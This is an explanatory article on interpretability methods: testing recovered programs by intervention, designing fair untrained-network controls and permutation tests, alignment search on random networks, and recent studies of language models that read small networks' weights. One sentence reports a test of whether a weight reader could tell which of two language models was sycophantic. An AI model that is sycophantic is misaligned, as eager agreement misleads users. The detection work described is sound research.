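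Different explanations can also get similarly high scores. Asiaee tested sets of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Each test ran the model on an altered sentence and restored the chosen heads' activations from the original one. Restoring three heads recovered 96.4% of the model's preference for the right name, and restoring thirteen recovered 97.2%. Such close scores give little evidence of how many heads belong in the explanation. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a score reliably but can't establish that the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

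### What observation can't settle

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* proves that observing a network for longer doesn't replace intervening on it. Suppose two programs fit everything observed but disagree about a share d of all possible interventions. Any set of predictions must then be wrong about at least a share d/2 of all possible interventions for one of the two programs.

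The paper applies the argument to a simplified version of its task with coloured digits, in which one digit points to the digit that determines the answer. Each digit is pure red or pure green, and in the observed images large digits are always red and small ones always green. The network first reduces each of the three digits to a single on/off value. Its responses to small red digits and large green digits have not been observed. That leaves two unknown responses for each of the three digits, or six in total, and so 2⁶ = 64 candidate programs.

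The interventions change the size or colour of digits, making at most two changes at a time. Predictions from observation alone will be wrong for at least 36% of these interventions in the worst case, averaged over the observed images, however many images have been seen. Such predictions could still be right for a particular network, and the figure holds only for this setting. The same argument gives a higher bound for f. Programs with m and n at the same location disagree on six sevenths of the swaps between inputs with nonzero b, so predictions based only on outputs must be wrong on at least 43% of those swaps for one of the two programs.

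The paper's method narrows down the candidates by running an intervention for which they predict different results and discarding those that predicted wrongly. It stops when the remaining candidates predict the same result for every permitted intervention. With at most two edits to an image, it never needed more than six interventions, the minimum for separating 64 candidates with yes/no answers. For f, the same approach would mean choosing sources like (1, 1, 1) over sources like (5, 3, 4).

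The method is reliable only if one of the candidates is right. The researchers built networks in which an internal unit correctly encoded whether the pointer digit was large, but the network computed its output by a second route that bypassed this unit. In every candidate, the unit affected the output, so the method never tested whether it did, and every certificate that covered interventions on internal units and allowed two changes was wrong. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 93% of these errors. A researcher comparing m with n should therefore test random pairs as well as the pairs that separate them, in case the network uses neither.

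### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers who train fifteen networks on f might want to know whether the networks all learned the same algorithm before working out what it is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test for this. Sun and Toneva accept that many programs can fit one network, and that the right program must pass an alignment test but wrong ones can pass too. They therefore compare families of networks, and treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

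The procedure creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, on the assumption that its algorithm stays the same. It then checks whether network A is closer to its own variant than to network B, and does the same for B. Two networks are close if a linear transformation can turn the hidden activations of one into those of the other. If A and B share an algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, and the resulting score, called congruity, is near 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, congruity is 0.

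Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms as RASP programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, compiled them into transformers, and made 100 variants of each with different weights and architectures. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it seems to measure how similar two algorithms are, not just whether they are the same.

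They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that the families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also have much else in common, so the score might partly reflect those other similarities. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

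The test with known algorithms is stronger evidence because the networks' architectures varied while the algorithm stayed the same. With ordinary networks, researchers must already know which parts they can safely change, so the procedure still requires some circuit analysis. For f, one could compare a trained network with two hand-built ones, one computing m and the other n. High congruity with only one would be useful evidence, though the trained network might resemble neither.

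### Does the explanation have to be unique?

One pragmatic reply is that an explanation needs only to predict the network's behaviour and let people change it. Méloux and colleagues point to a recent dispute about distributed alignment search. Critics argued that swapping activations along a fitted direction can activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Defenders of the method replied, among other things, that its explanations can still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour.

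Geiger, Harding and Icard take a similar view. For them, explaining a result means finding what makes a difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened otherwise, and making some control possible. An explanation that predicts the effects of interventions does much of this.

Two explanations can both pass without conflicting. A network could compute ab in one layer, turn it into (ab + c)/b in the next, and multiply by b at the end, handling b = 0 separately. Since (ab + c)/b equals a + c/b, the network would pass the test for m in one layer and for n in another, and each program would correctly describe part of what it does.

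The pragmatic reply works less well for dormant pathways. If a swap makes the network behave in a way it never does on ordinary inputs, correctly predicting the result helps someone who wants to control the network by such swaps, but it doesn't show that the network takes the program's steps when nobody intervenes. Someone who adopts the pragmatic view should claim only that swapping these activations between these inputs changes the output as the program predicts.

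## Designing a fair untrained-network control

An untrained network's random weights still compute a function, often a simple one. For example, a network to be trained on f(a, b, c) = (ab + c) mod 7 might start with weights that make it answer 4 on all 343 inputs. An extraction method that returns the program "answer 4" has described this network exactly, so the result should not count as a false positive.

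The untrained network also has internal structure. Each unit in the first hidden layer adds three random numbers, one that depends on a, one on b and one on c, plus a bias, then applies ReLU. A method that reports "three lookup tables, added together" correctly describes each of these units.

So the control has to test the specific claim that researchers make about the trained network, not just count the programs that the method finds in untrained ones. If they claim that a trained network computes ab and then adds c, they have to measure how often the method reports an ab step in networks that never learned to multiply. If they claim that training made the network unusually simple, they have to check whether untrained networks yield programs that are just as short and accurate. The network that always answers 4 refutes the claim about simplicity but doesn't affect the claim about ab.

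### The same treatment for every network

Most extraction methods involve decisions that somebody made while looking at a trained network, so giving an untrained one the same treatment takes some planning. For f, a fair comparison would follow these rules:

- Every control has the same layers, widths and 21 on/off inputs as the trained network.
- The search uses the same library of formulas, has the same budget and follows the same stopping rule. If the researchers added logarithms to the library because the trained network seemed to need them, the controls get logarithms too.
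- If the researchers ran the search three times on the trained network and kept the best result, they do the same for each control.
- Choices such as which units to ignore and how to order the numbers from 0 to 6 stay the same throughout.
- The method can always report that it found nothing.
- There are many controls, each with its own seed.
- The researchers decide what counts as success before they see any scores.
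- Whoever interprets the results doesn't know which network is which.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) tests whether a language model can tell what a network does from its weights. The prompt has the same wording for every network and always allows "untrained" as an answer, so the model can report finding nothing. In one experiment, the untrained networks come from two kinds of random initialisation, which guards against a result that depends on the kind used.

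A study that fixes its criteria in advance may fail to meet them. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of its input each layer of an image-recognition network preserves by fitting a decoder that reconstructs the input from the layer's output. Before the study, they set two standards for the decoders. A larger decoder had to give nearly the same result in at least 80% of cases, and a decoder had to do badly on scrambled targets, which contained nothing to learn, in at least 90%. Of the 60 cases, only 63% met the first standard and 58% met the second. The researchers reported both failures and relied on a narrower finding, that the simplest and the largest decoder agreed in 18 of 20 comparisons on whether the trained or the random layer preserved more of the input.

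Blinding is difficult because anyone who runs the networks on a few inputs can spot the trained one. It gets f right, while a network that always gives the same answer is right one time in seven. Its weights can also identify it, since they may have grown during training. It is probably safest to automate the whole procedure and save its output before anyone opens the list of which network is which. If a person has to interpret something, they should see only what the interpretation requires.

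### Correcting agreement for a favourite answer

A useless program can have high agreement with a network. Suppose an untrained network outputs 4 on 240 of the 343 inputs. A program that always outputs 4 then has 70% agreement without using a, b or c. A longer program adds a rule to output 0 whenever a = 2 and b = 3. This rule matches the network for all seven values of c and raises agreement to 247 inputs, or 72%.

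The corrected score is the share of the remaining disagreement that the longer program removes:

(agreement − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.72 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.07

A program that does no better than the best constant answer scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The baseline is the best constant answer's agreement with the network, so it must be computed separately for each network. A trained network that computes f correctly gives each answer on 49 inputs, so its baseline is only 14.3%, and a program that agrees with it on 72% of inputs would score 0.67.

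When a method reports its best result out of many, the baseline has to account for the search. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for concepts such as animals and emotions in the activations of language models. For each concept, they took 50 words and searched for the single activation whose sign best separates those words from the rest of the vocabulary. A useless activation would score 0.5 on average, but Qwen 3.5-4B has 2,560 activations in each layer, and the best of 2,560 useless ones would score higher than that. When they repeated the search for 100 random sets of 50 words, 5% of the sets reached a score of about 0.65, so a real concept has to beat that score.

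Symbolic regression has the same problem, because a search through a million formulas will probably find one that beats the best constant by luck. Correcting for a favourite answer doesn't account for this, but running the same search on untrained networks does.

### How many controls

Suppose the trained network gets a higher corrected score than each of 19 untrained networks. If training made no difference to the score, each of the 20 networks would be equally likely to come first, so the trained one would do so with probability 1/20. This is the permutation p-value, and in general it is

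p = (1 + k) / (1 + N),

where N is the number of controls and k is the number that score at least as high as the trained network. With 19 controls, p can't fall below 0.05. Reaching 0.01 takes 99 controls, which is affordable for networks the size of f's and out of the question for most language models.

Training several networks often needs fewer networks in total than adding controls to a single trained one. With three trained and three untrained networks, there are 20 possible sets of three top scorers. If the three trained networks score highest, p is 1/20, the same as when one trained network outscores 19 controls, but with six networks instead of twenty. With five of each, p is 1/252 if all the trained networks outscore all the untrained ones. The conclusion then applies to the training set-up, which is usually what researchers want to know about, rather than to one particular network.

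A small p-value doesn't mean a large difference, so readers need the scores themselves. A trained network compared with 19 controls that score between 0.50 and 0.51 gets p = 1/20 whether it scores 0.52 or 0.98.

Researchers who report the best of ten layers can divide the threshold by ten, as with intervention scores, but that lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005 and requires 199 controls. They need fewer controls if they also pick the best of ten layers in every control and compare the trained network's best score with those, because each control then also has ten chances to get a high score by luck.

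A related test compares an explanation with random alternatives inside the same network. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) draw random circuits and test whether the proposed circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour better than, say, 90% of them. If it beats all n random circuits, the p-value is 0.9ⁿ, so 29 circuits are enough to get below 0.05. Shi and colleagues point out that the test's difficulty depends on the choice of random circuits. Circuits of the same size are easy to beat, and using larger ones makes the test harder.

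Shi and colleagues also ran three much stricter tests on six circuits from the literature. The two that people had built into a model by hand passed all three. Of the four that researchers had found in trained transformers, one passed two tests, one passed one and two passed none, although Shi and colleagues conclude that all four are far from random. A circuit can therefore do better than chance and still be far from a complete explanation. And since every random circuit comes from the same trained network as the circuit being tested, comparing the two can't establish whether training produced the structure.

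### What each control holds fixed

An untrained network usually has smaller weights and different active units than a trained one, and its activations may differ less between inputs. Any of these differences could make a method score lower on the untrained network, even if the trained network has no ab step. Controls that keep more of the trained network leave fewer possible explanations for a lower score.

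| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | Architecture and encoding | Everything that training did |
| Matched weight scale | Mean and spread of the weights in each layer | The individual weights |
| Shuffled weights | The exact weights in each layer | Their positions |
| One transferred property | One chosen property, such as the share of inactive units | The rest |
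| Random labels | Training, on the same inputs | The rule that links inputs to answers |

Shuffling preserves details that matching the scale loses, such as a few very large weights among many near zero. A researcher can also shuffle only some of the weights. In a network for f, each unit in the first hidden layer has seven weights for a. Shuffling only those seven would break up any wave across the numbers 0 to 6 while preserving how strongly the unit depends on a. The shuffle must change the function the network computes, so it is not enough to reorder the hidden units and move their incoming and outgoing weights with them. *Same Fix, Different Weights* uses that reordering as a change that should leave a correct reading unaltered.

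In the newest of these approaches, Spiridonov and colleagues gave random layers one property at a time from a trained network. Any weight matrix combines a set of directions, called singular vectors, with the amounts by which it stretches its input along them, called singular values. Copying the trained singular vectors made random layers preserve more of their input in 11 of 13 networks. Copying either the singular values or the share of inputs for which each unit is inactive made them preserve less in all 13.

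These effects can cancel. In ResNet50, trained and random layers differed by only 0.003 on average, on a scale where 1 means perfect reconstruction. Someone using only the fresh initialisation would have concluded that training changed almost nothing. But copying the singular vectors raised the result by 0.035, while copying the singular values or the inactivity lowered it by 0.021 and 0.022 respectively. The researchers had decided beforehand that a property "explained" a network's difference if copying it removed at least half of the squared difference. No property met this threshold in every network, though five of the nine networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection each had one that met it. The researchers stress that this is an association and doesn't prove a cause.

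Those networks classify images, and arithmetic networks may behave differently, but the same design applies to them. If a random network with the trained network's singular values scored as high as the trained network, the score would reflect how strongly the weights stretch their input, whether or not the trained network has an ab step.

### Training on random labels

Of the controls, a network trained on random labels has the most in common with the real one. For f, the researcher shuffles the column of 343 answers, so that each answer still occurs 49 times but no longer follows from a, b and c. A network then trains until it has memorised the list. It has had the same training as the real one and distinguishes all 343 inputs. If a method finds ab in this network, it would presumably find ab in any network that can tell its inputs apart.

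The shuffled list contains about 963 bits, or half a bit per parameter in a network with two hidden layers of 32 units (1,991 parameters), so capacity shouldn't be an obstacle. But the list has no rule to generalise, so the network has to train on all 343 inputs. For a fair comparison, the researcher should also train a copy of the real network on all 343.

A milder version scrambles only the multiplication table. Keep its 49 entries but assign them to the pairs (a, b) at random, and train the network to look up the entry and add c. This network has good reason to form an intermediate value, but the value isn't ab. On average, the scrambled table agrees with the real one on about eight of its 49 entries. A sound method should recover the scrambled table. If it reports multiplication, the answer came from the analyst's expectations or from the formula library. (Both versions are illustrations,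 not reported experiments.)

### Alignment search on random networks

Fitting an alignment map is also a search, so it needs the same kind of control. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search and tried it on random networks.

Given two pairs of objects, the task was to decide whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. In a trained network with 16 hidden units per layer, every swap produced the output the program predicted with the best map in the first layer. That result is the best of three attempts, scored on the pairs used to fit the map, so a fair control would also need three attempts. Swap accuracy in small random networks stayed at chance, 50%, but it began to rise once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers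 in the input.

Geiger and colleagues had predicted this, since more units mean more random structure to search. They took the result as reassurance that the method can't build new behaviour out of random structure. That seems right for small networks, but for wide ones the same result gives reason to doubt it. In the running example, a weighted sum of 32 activations plus a constant has 33 adjustable numbers, which is too few to match ab on 343 inputs by luck, but a weighted sum of 2,000 activations has enough.

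A more flexible map enlarges the search just as a wider layer does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can take any form, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that does the task. For f, suppose a layer gives each of the 343 inputs its own pattern of activations, and each of the seven answers follows from some pattern. An unrestricted map can then assign each pattern the correct value of ab and, after a swap, output a pattern that leads to whatever answer the program predicts. The multiplication is done by the map, which could compute a + c/b just as easily.

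The proof makes five assumptions:

1. One can list the inputs, even if the list is infinite.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. Every possible output is reachable from every layer.
4. The network has enough room for the program's variables, in the right order.
5. The network already does the task.

The last assumption excludes untrained networks from the theorem, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. On the task with two pairs of objects, a flexible map reached over 80% accuracy on a random network with 16 hidden units per layer, the size at which a rotation finds nothing. Corrected for the 50% chance level, that score is above 0.6.

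Sutter and colleagues found a more extreme result in language models, using sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model has to name the recipient. The proposed program first works out the order of the names. With a flexible map, this program aligned perfectly with random models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models, which never learn the task, aligned less well after training than before it, so they would have ranked last against random controls.

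In the largest model, a flexible map with eight layers scored nearly 100% from the first step of training to the last, while a linear map roughly tracked the model's progress on the task and came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained. It would therefore make sense to fit several maps of increasing flexibility to both trained and untrained networks and report how the gap between them changes with flexibility. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify trusting the linear map more, and its score also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy.

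In the other result, flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that were absent from the fitting data. For f, testing the map on products held back from the fitting would show whether it had only memorised which pattern belongs to which input. If the trained network passes this test and 19 untrained ones don't, the map's flexibility is no longer a good explanation for the trained network's success.

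### Random transformers that can add

In the alignment experiments, the map performed computation that the network didn't. Zhong and Andreas found in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) that a random network can also perform much of the computation itself. They froze the interior of two-layer transformers at its random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the final layer that produces the scores.

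With 1,024 numbers in each vector, these transformers learned addition mod 199 perfectly, along with ten-digit addition, checking brackets and looking up a value in a list. With only 16, the frozen transformer got 1.3% of the modular sums right, while a fully trained one of the same size got 97.2%. The input and output layers both had to be trainable. When only the output layer was trained, a wide transformer got 47.9% of its training sums right and 0.4% of new ones.

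The trained embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks for modular addition. Zhong and Andreas also computed the two measures that earlier work had used to distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm. Both were 0.88, which they call consistent with the Clock. That is debatable, because distance irrelevance is close to its value in the original Clock network, but the other measure is closer to its value in the Pizza network.

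A network with frozen random middle layers and trained input and output layers would be a useful extra control. It solves the task, as the real network does, so a blinded analyst can't tell them apart by accuracy. Any structure in its middle layers was either random or came from the trained layers. An extraction method that fits its own encoder or readout to a network does something very similar to training those outer layers. If such a method reports addition in the middle of a wide network, the random weights there might have supported addition from the start.

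Random interiors were much worse at memorising. Zhong and Andreas generated an arbitrary table that assigned a number from 1 to 512 to each of 262,144 pairs, a task close to a random-label control. A fully trained transformer with 128 numbers per vector learned 80.5% of the table, or about 2.9 bits per trainable parameter. One with a frozen random interior learned 4.5%, or 0.4 bits per parameter. The transformers that did perfect arithmetic were eight times as wide, and the table was far longer than the 39,601 possible sums mod 199, so these results don't show that random weights are better suited to rules than to lists.

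### Two controls with opposite results

Studies of larger models show that results depend heavily on what a method counts as a discovery. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train to reconstruct a layer's activations with only a few of its own units, called latents, active at a time. They hope each latent stands for a recognisable feature, such as words about weather. To measure this, they have one language model write an explanation of a latent from example texts, then score how well a model can use the explanation to pick out examples in which the right words are marked.

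*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares these scores for trained Pythia models and several random versions. One version used the original starting weights. Others replaced each weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, and either kept the trained embeddings or randomized them too. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. A baseline that fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every word scored near chance, so the scoring could detect when structure was absent.

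On the standard quality measures, the versions with matched noise generally resembled the trained model more than the original starting weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the weights change in size during training. A study that used only a fresh initialisation as a control would therefore have made training look more important than it was.

The random versions did score relatively low in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also point to two earlier studies in which random controls scored clearly lower, one on single-layer transformers and one on models trained on chess games. Even in their own experiments, a different measure separated trained models from random ones. Latents in the trained models responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, while most latents in the random models responded to only one or a few words at every depth.

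In June 2026, a random control gave a much clearer separation. Nalagatla and colleagues repeated their search for 175 concepts in untrained models, where a concept counted as found if its score was at least 0.75:

| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, untrained | Concepts found, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
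| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

They also used the method to search for groups of words without a list of concepts. Starting from 200 points in each untrained model, they found only one group across all the models. It was in Mistral and included "widely", "itched" and "installed".

The gap is wide, but the control used one seed per model, so the spread between random models is unknown. The averages are safer than the counts, because Gemma's trained average is only just above the cut-off. Gemma's average was 0.877 in the paper's main experiment, so the control evidently used a somewhat different procedure for the trained models as well.

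The same paper plotted all of a model's activations from layer to layer and found a widening lattice that looked the same for every prompt. Random models, used as a control, produced the lattice too, so the paper concluded that training creates some of the detail inside the lattice but not the lattice itself.

The two studies differ in what could earn a random network a good result. A sparse autoencoder trains on running text, where words recur, so a latent that detects one common word is easy to explain and scores highly. Nalagatla and colleagues presented each word once, by itself, and looked for activations shared by many related words. Random weights give no reason for "dog" and "horse" to share activations. This difference probably explains much of the contrast, though no experiment has compared the two methods on the same random models.

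The same choice would arise with a network for f. Exactly three of its 21 inputs are on at any time, and a random layer would largely preserve that pattern. A sparse autoencoder could well find a latent for "a = 3" in an untrained network, and the explanation of that latent would be correct. A latent for "ab = 6" would have to respond to all six pairs (a, b) with that product and to none of the other 43. The encoding doesn't group those six pairs together, so the latent for "ab = 6" is the one to look for in the controls.

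### Structure that was there before training

Some researchers will argue that a high score on a random network reflects real structure, not an error. Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that a random network preserves or amplifies the sparse structure of its input, and that a sparse autoencoder describes that simple computation faithfully. In an older example, recurrent networks sort recent symbols into clusters before any training. More strikingly, random transformers can add once they have suitable embeddings.

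The objection is sound and limits what a failed control can prove. If a method scores as high on untrained networks as on the trained one, the score is not evidence of learning. The description of the trained network might still be accurate, which can be tested by comparing its outputs with the network's on the same inputs and by intervening on the network's internals.

A network can use something it never had to learn. Suppose the random first layer of a wide network for f already lets a weighted sum pick out ab, and training adjusts only the later layers to take that sum and add c. The trained network then computes ab on the way to its answer. A control that only tests for ab in the activations would detect it before and after training, which would suggest that nothing had changed. A control based on swaps with a simple, fixed map would show a difference, because the untrained network's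 later layers don't add c to the product. For a claim about an algorithm, it is therefore better to compare how the networks use a value than whether it is present.

The most direct way to measure what training added is to save each network's starting weights and use them as its control. The researcher runs the same extraction on both versions and compares their scores within each pair, which reduces the effect of differences between seeds. If training made no difference, either version would be equally likely to score higher, and the chance of the trained version scoring higher in all of five pairs would be 1 in 32. This comparison doesn't separate the arithmetic from everything else that training changes, such as the size of the weights, so the researcher also needs the shuffled and random-label controls.

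## Language models that read weights and the controls they need

The methods described so far require the analyst to choose a basis, a library of formulas or a list of rival programs. In a blog post of 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT claimed that a language model often needs none of these. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest leading model, the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks did. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reported that Astra worked out from one list of weights that the network had learned to play Pong.

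A weight reader is a language model used to read a trained network's weights. Its answers need the same checks as any recovered program. They are also harder to verify because the model's training text describes most of the tasks that people train small networks on, so the model can give the right answer without working it out from the weights.

### The MIT experiments

Ahmed (2026) summarises the MIT group's tests of Astra in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Astra identified the game that a small network plays, the shape that a small image generator draws, and the language of the text used to train a tiny transformer. It could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too eager to agree with the user), but it could after inspecting their attention patterns.

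The game networks take a 10 × 10 board as input and output a move. The board has several channels, one for each kind of object, and the reader's prompt labels them: the player's piece, moving objects, rewards, obstacles and the previous frame. For a network that computes f(a, b, c) = (ab + c) mod 7, a comparable hint would be which seven inputs belong to a.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiments at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 out of 12 attempts, three for each of four networks. Astra named the right shape in 9 out of 9 attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 8 out of 9. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so their answers must have depended on the weights.

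Other models did worse on this control. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right in 11 of 28 attempts on real weights and 4 of 14 on shuffled ones, a small difference. Given shuffled game networks, it answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight, with a median confidence of 80%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts on real weights and 17 of 116 on shuffled ones. It evidently extracted some information from the weights, but not enough to make a single answer reliable.

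Critics responded within days. Goworek and colleagues report that Matthew Honnibal objected to the phrase "natively reading weights" because it covers very different set-ups. Only three of the MIT experiments used raw weights alone, while all the language-model experiments let Astra run Python. Fazl Barez, who was not involved in the work, told Hindustan Times that the ability probably emerged only because Astra had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

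### A game network turned back into Python

The most impressive reading in the replication is of a network with 20,486 weights that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air. Goworek and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 and Astra the weights, the game's rules and its source code, and asked each to write a Python program that does the same as the network. Both models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game.

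Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games, they also scored exactly what the network scored, 502.9 on average. In both models' accounts, two hidden units detect the ball's direction, four others work out where it will come down, and the next layer steers the paddle there. Neither model found any connection to the bricks, which the network ignores. In a further test, the models achieved the same result without being told anything about the game.

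But Astra had written this network weight by weight from a description of the game, without any training. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, so that layer's units act as on/off switches. In a Breakout network trained by reinforcement learning, nearly all the weights are nonzero, with a median size of 0.08. Goworek and colleagues describe the written network as a compiled program, so the readers had in effect decompiled it.

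The result is a good test of the readers because Astra had described its design when it wrote the network, and the reading matched that description. The same two models also decompiled three worse Breakout networks, one by Opus 5.5 itself and two by earlier language models, which scored 336, 14 and 1. The decompiled programs matched their networks in every state tested, including the mistakes, so the readers were describing the networks and not just writing good Breakout players. However, language models wrote all of these networks, so the results are a poor guide to trained networks, which may not contain a plan that fits into a few lines of Python.

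### Trained networks and their first layer

For the trained game networks, much of the answer is visible in the first layer, as Sean Goedecke showed in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. Each cell of the board feeds into 32 hidden units, and a few lines of code colour the cell by the overall size of those 32 weights. In the resulting picture, a person can see the row where Breakout's paddle moves, the column where Pong's paddle moves, and the corridors of Pac-Man's maze.

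The pictures come from the way training works. If an object never appears in a certain cell, that input is always zero, so training never adjusts its weights and they stay near their small starting values. The first layer therefore keeps a record of where things were on the board. (A network for f would keep no such record, since each of its 21 inputs is on for exactly 49 of the 343 cases.)

To see what else Astra could read, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the MIT experiments. The first was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up from nine holes. In the second, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. In the third, the player moves along the middle row and shoots up and down at targets.

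Astra recovered the layout in every run but mostly missed the rules. It even found the right six holes in an earlier Whac-A-Mole network that had trained for less time and used only six. However, it described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, but the player has to stand there and choose "do nothing", which whacks the mole. It never identified the spaceship as the source of the bullets, and it called the asteroid game Frogger all three times.

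In one run on the shooting game, Astra inferred behaviour as well as layout. It reasoned that if the player never leaves the middle row but the actions "up" and "down" have strong weights of their own, they must do something other than move the player. It correctly concluded, with 64% confidence, that they fire shots. In the other two runs, it mistook the targets for things to catch.

Results elsewhere are also mixed. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) conclude from a benchmark of 42 tasks that the best language models can already read small networks. In *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, Alvi and Arróyave (2026) had considerable success with networks that language models wrote, but less when they asked the models to read or edit trained networks.

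### Image classifiers with renamed outputs

Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each, as text rounded to three decimals. Opus had no tools, dataset or class names. Three of the networks had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When Ahmed asked which dataset two of them had trained on, Opus named CIFAR-10 both times, with 90% and 92% confidence. It also correctly cited as evidence that seven hidden units in the output layer push the four vehicle classes one way and the six animal classes the other.

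Opus was good at this kind of local arithmetic. The networks keep a running estimate of each channel's variance. This estimate starts at 1 and by default retains nine tenths of its old value at each training step. In a network that Ahmed had stopped training after three steps, Opus saw values near 0.9³ = 0.729 and correctly inferred that the network had trained for about three steps.

To test whether Opus could identify the classes from the weights, Ahmed renumbered them. In CIFAR-10's usual order, the vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7, which leaves the network's accuracy at 82% and doesn't change any feature it has learned. Opus found the group {2, 4, 5, 7} in the weights but reported that the groups matched the standard order, and it misinterpreted all nine pairs of classes that it tried to interpret. It mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse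 because deer and horse normally have those numbers.

Ahmed also scrambled the values within each array of weights. The scrambled network classified 7.78% of images correctly, slightly below chance. Opus correctly reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing, but it didn't report that the weights had been altered, and its best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Ahmed had set a scoring rule beforehand that counted this as a pass because the confidence was under 50%.

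When a network had been trained on a less famous dataset, Opus tended to name a famous one. It named MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for networks that had learned Japanese characters, and CIFAR-10 for networks that had learned to recognise fast food. It described a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs, and identified the network's output for trees as "frog" because a green feature favoured that output.

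According to their own reports, the sessions read the first and last layers closely and only sampled those in between. Following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be beyond any reader. Ahmed also ran most conditions only once, and the renumbering test used a prompt that invited the name of a well-known dataset. The errors are still informative because they follow CIFAR-10's numbering so exactly.

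The same method would work on a network for f. Suppose the analyst moves every output up by one place, so that the score for 3 becomes the score for 4, and the score for 6 becomes the score for 0. The network now computes (ab + c + 1) mod 7. If a reader recognises a familiar exercise and still answers (ab + c) mod 7, its formula will disagree with the network on all 343 inputs.

### Brain recordings

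*Mixed Signals* (Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza, 2026) tested weight readers on networks that classify EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Each network had only 2,730 weights and had learned one of three tasks, such as telling whether a person's eyes were open or closed. The reader had to choose among six candidate tasks, three real ones and three decoys, so random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

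The best score on trained networks was 0.33, twice the chance level, by the open-weight model GLM-5.3 when the prompt included the electrode names. GLM scored 0.29 on the control networks, which have no task to find. Without these controls, the 0.33 might have been mistaken for a weak ability to read weights. Only two of the four controls were untrained, with random weights; the other two had been trained on shuffled labels.

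A score of 0.29 is possible on the controls because of how the researchers scored them. A control has no right answer, so they compared each reply with all three real tasks and averaged the results. A reply that names any real task scores one third, and a reply that names a decoy scores zero. Seven real tasks in eight runs would give 7/24, or 0.29. On trained networks, a reader that ignored the weights and always named a real task would also average one third, provided that each task came up equally often. So GLM needed only to avoid the decoys, which it could do without reading any weights.

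Opus 5.5 had a wider gap, scoring 22% on trained networks and 0% on the controls. But 22% is four runs out of 18, which is close to chance, and Varam and colleagues found that Opus usually identified the dataset from the electrodes and sampling rate and then picked the most familiar task. They had decided in advance that a successful reader must score at least 60% on trained networks and at most 30% on controls, and no reader came close to 60% on trained networks.

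### How recognition can pass for computation

A reader can recognise a network in more than one way, and the prompt alone may be enough. Anyone familiar with this kind of research who saw 21 inputs and seven outputs would guess arithmetic mod 7, and ab + c would be a reasonable next guess.

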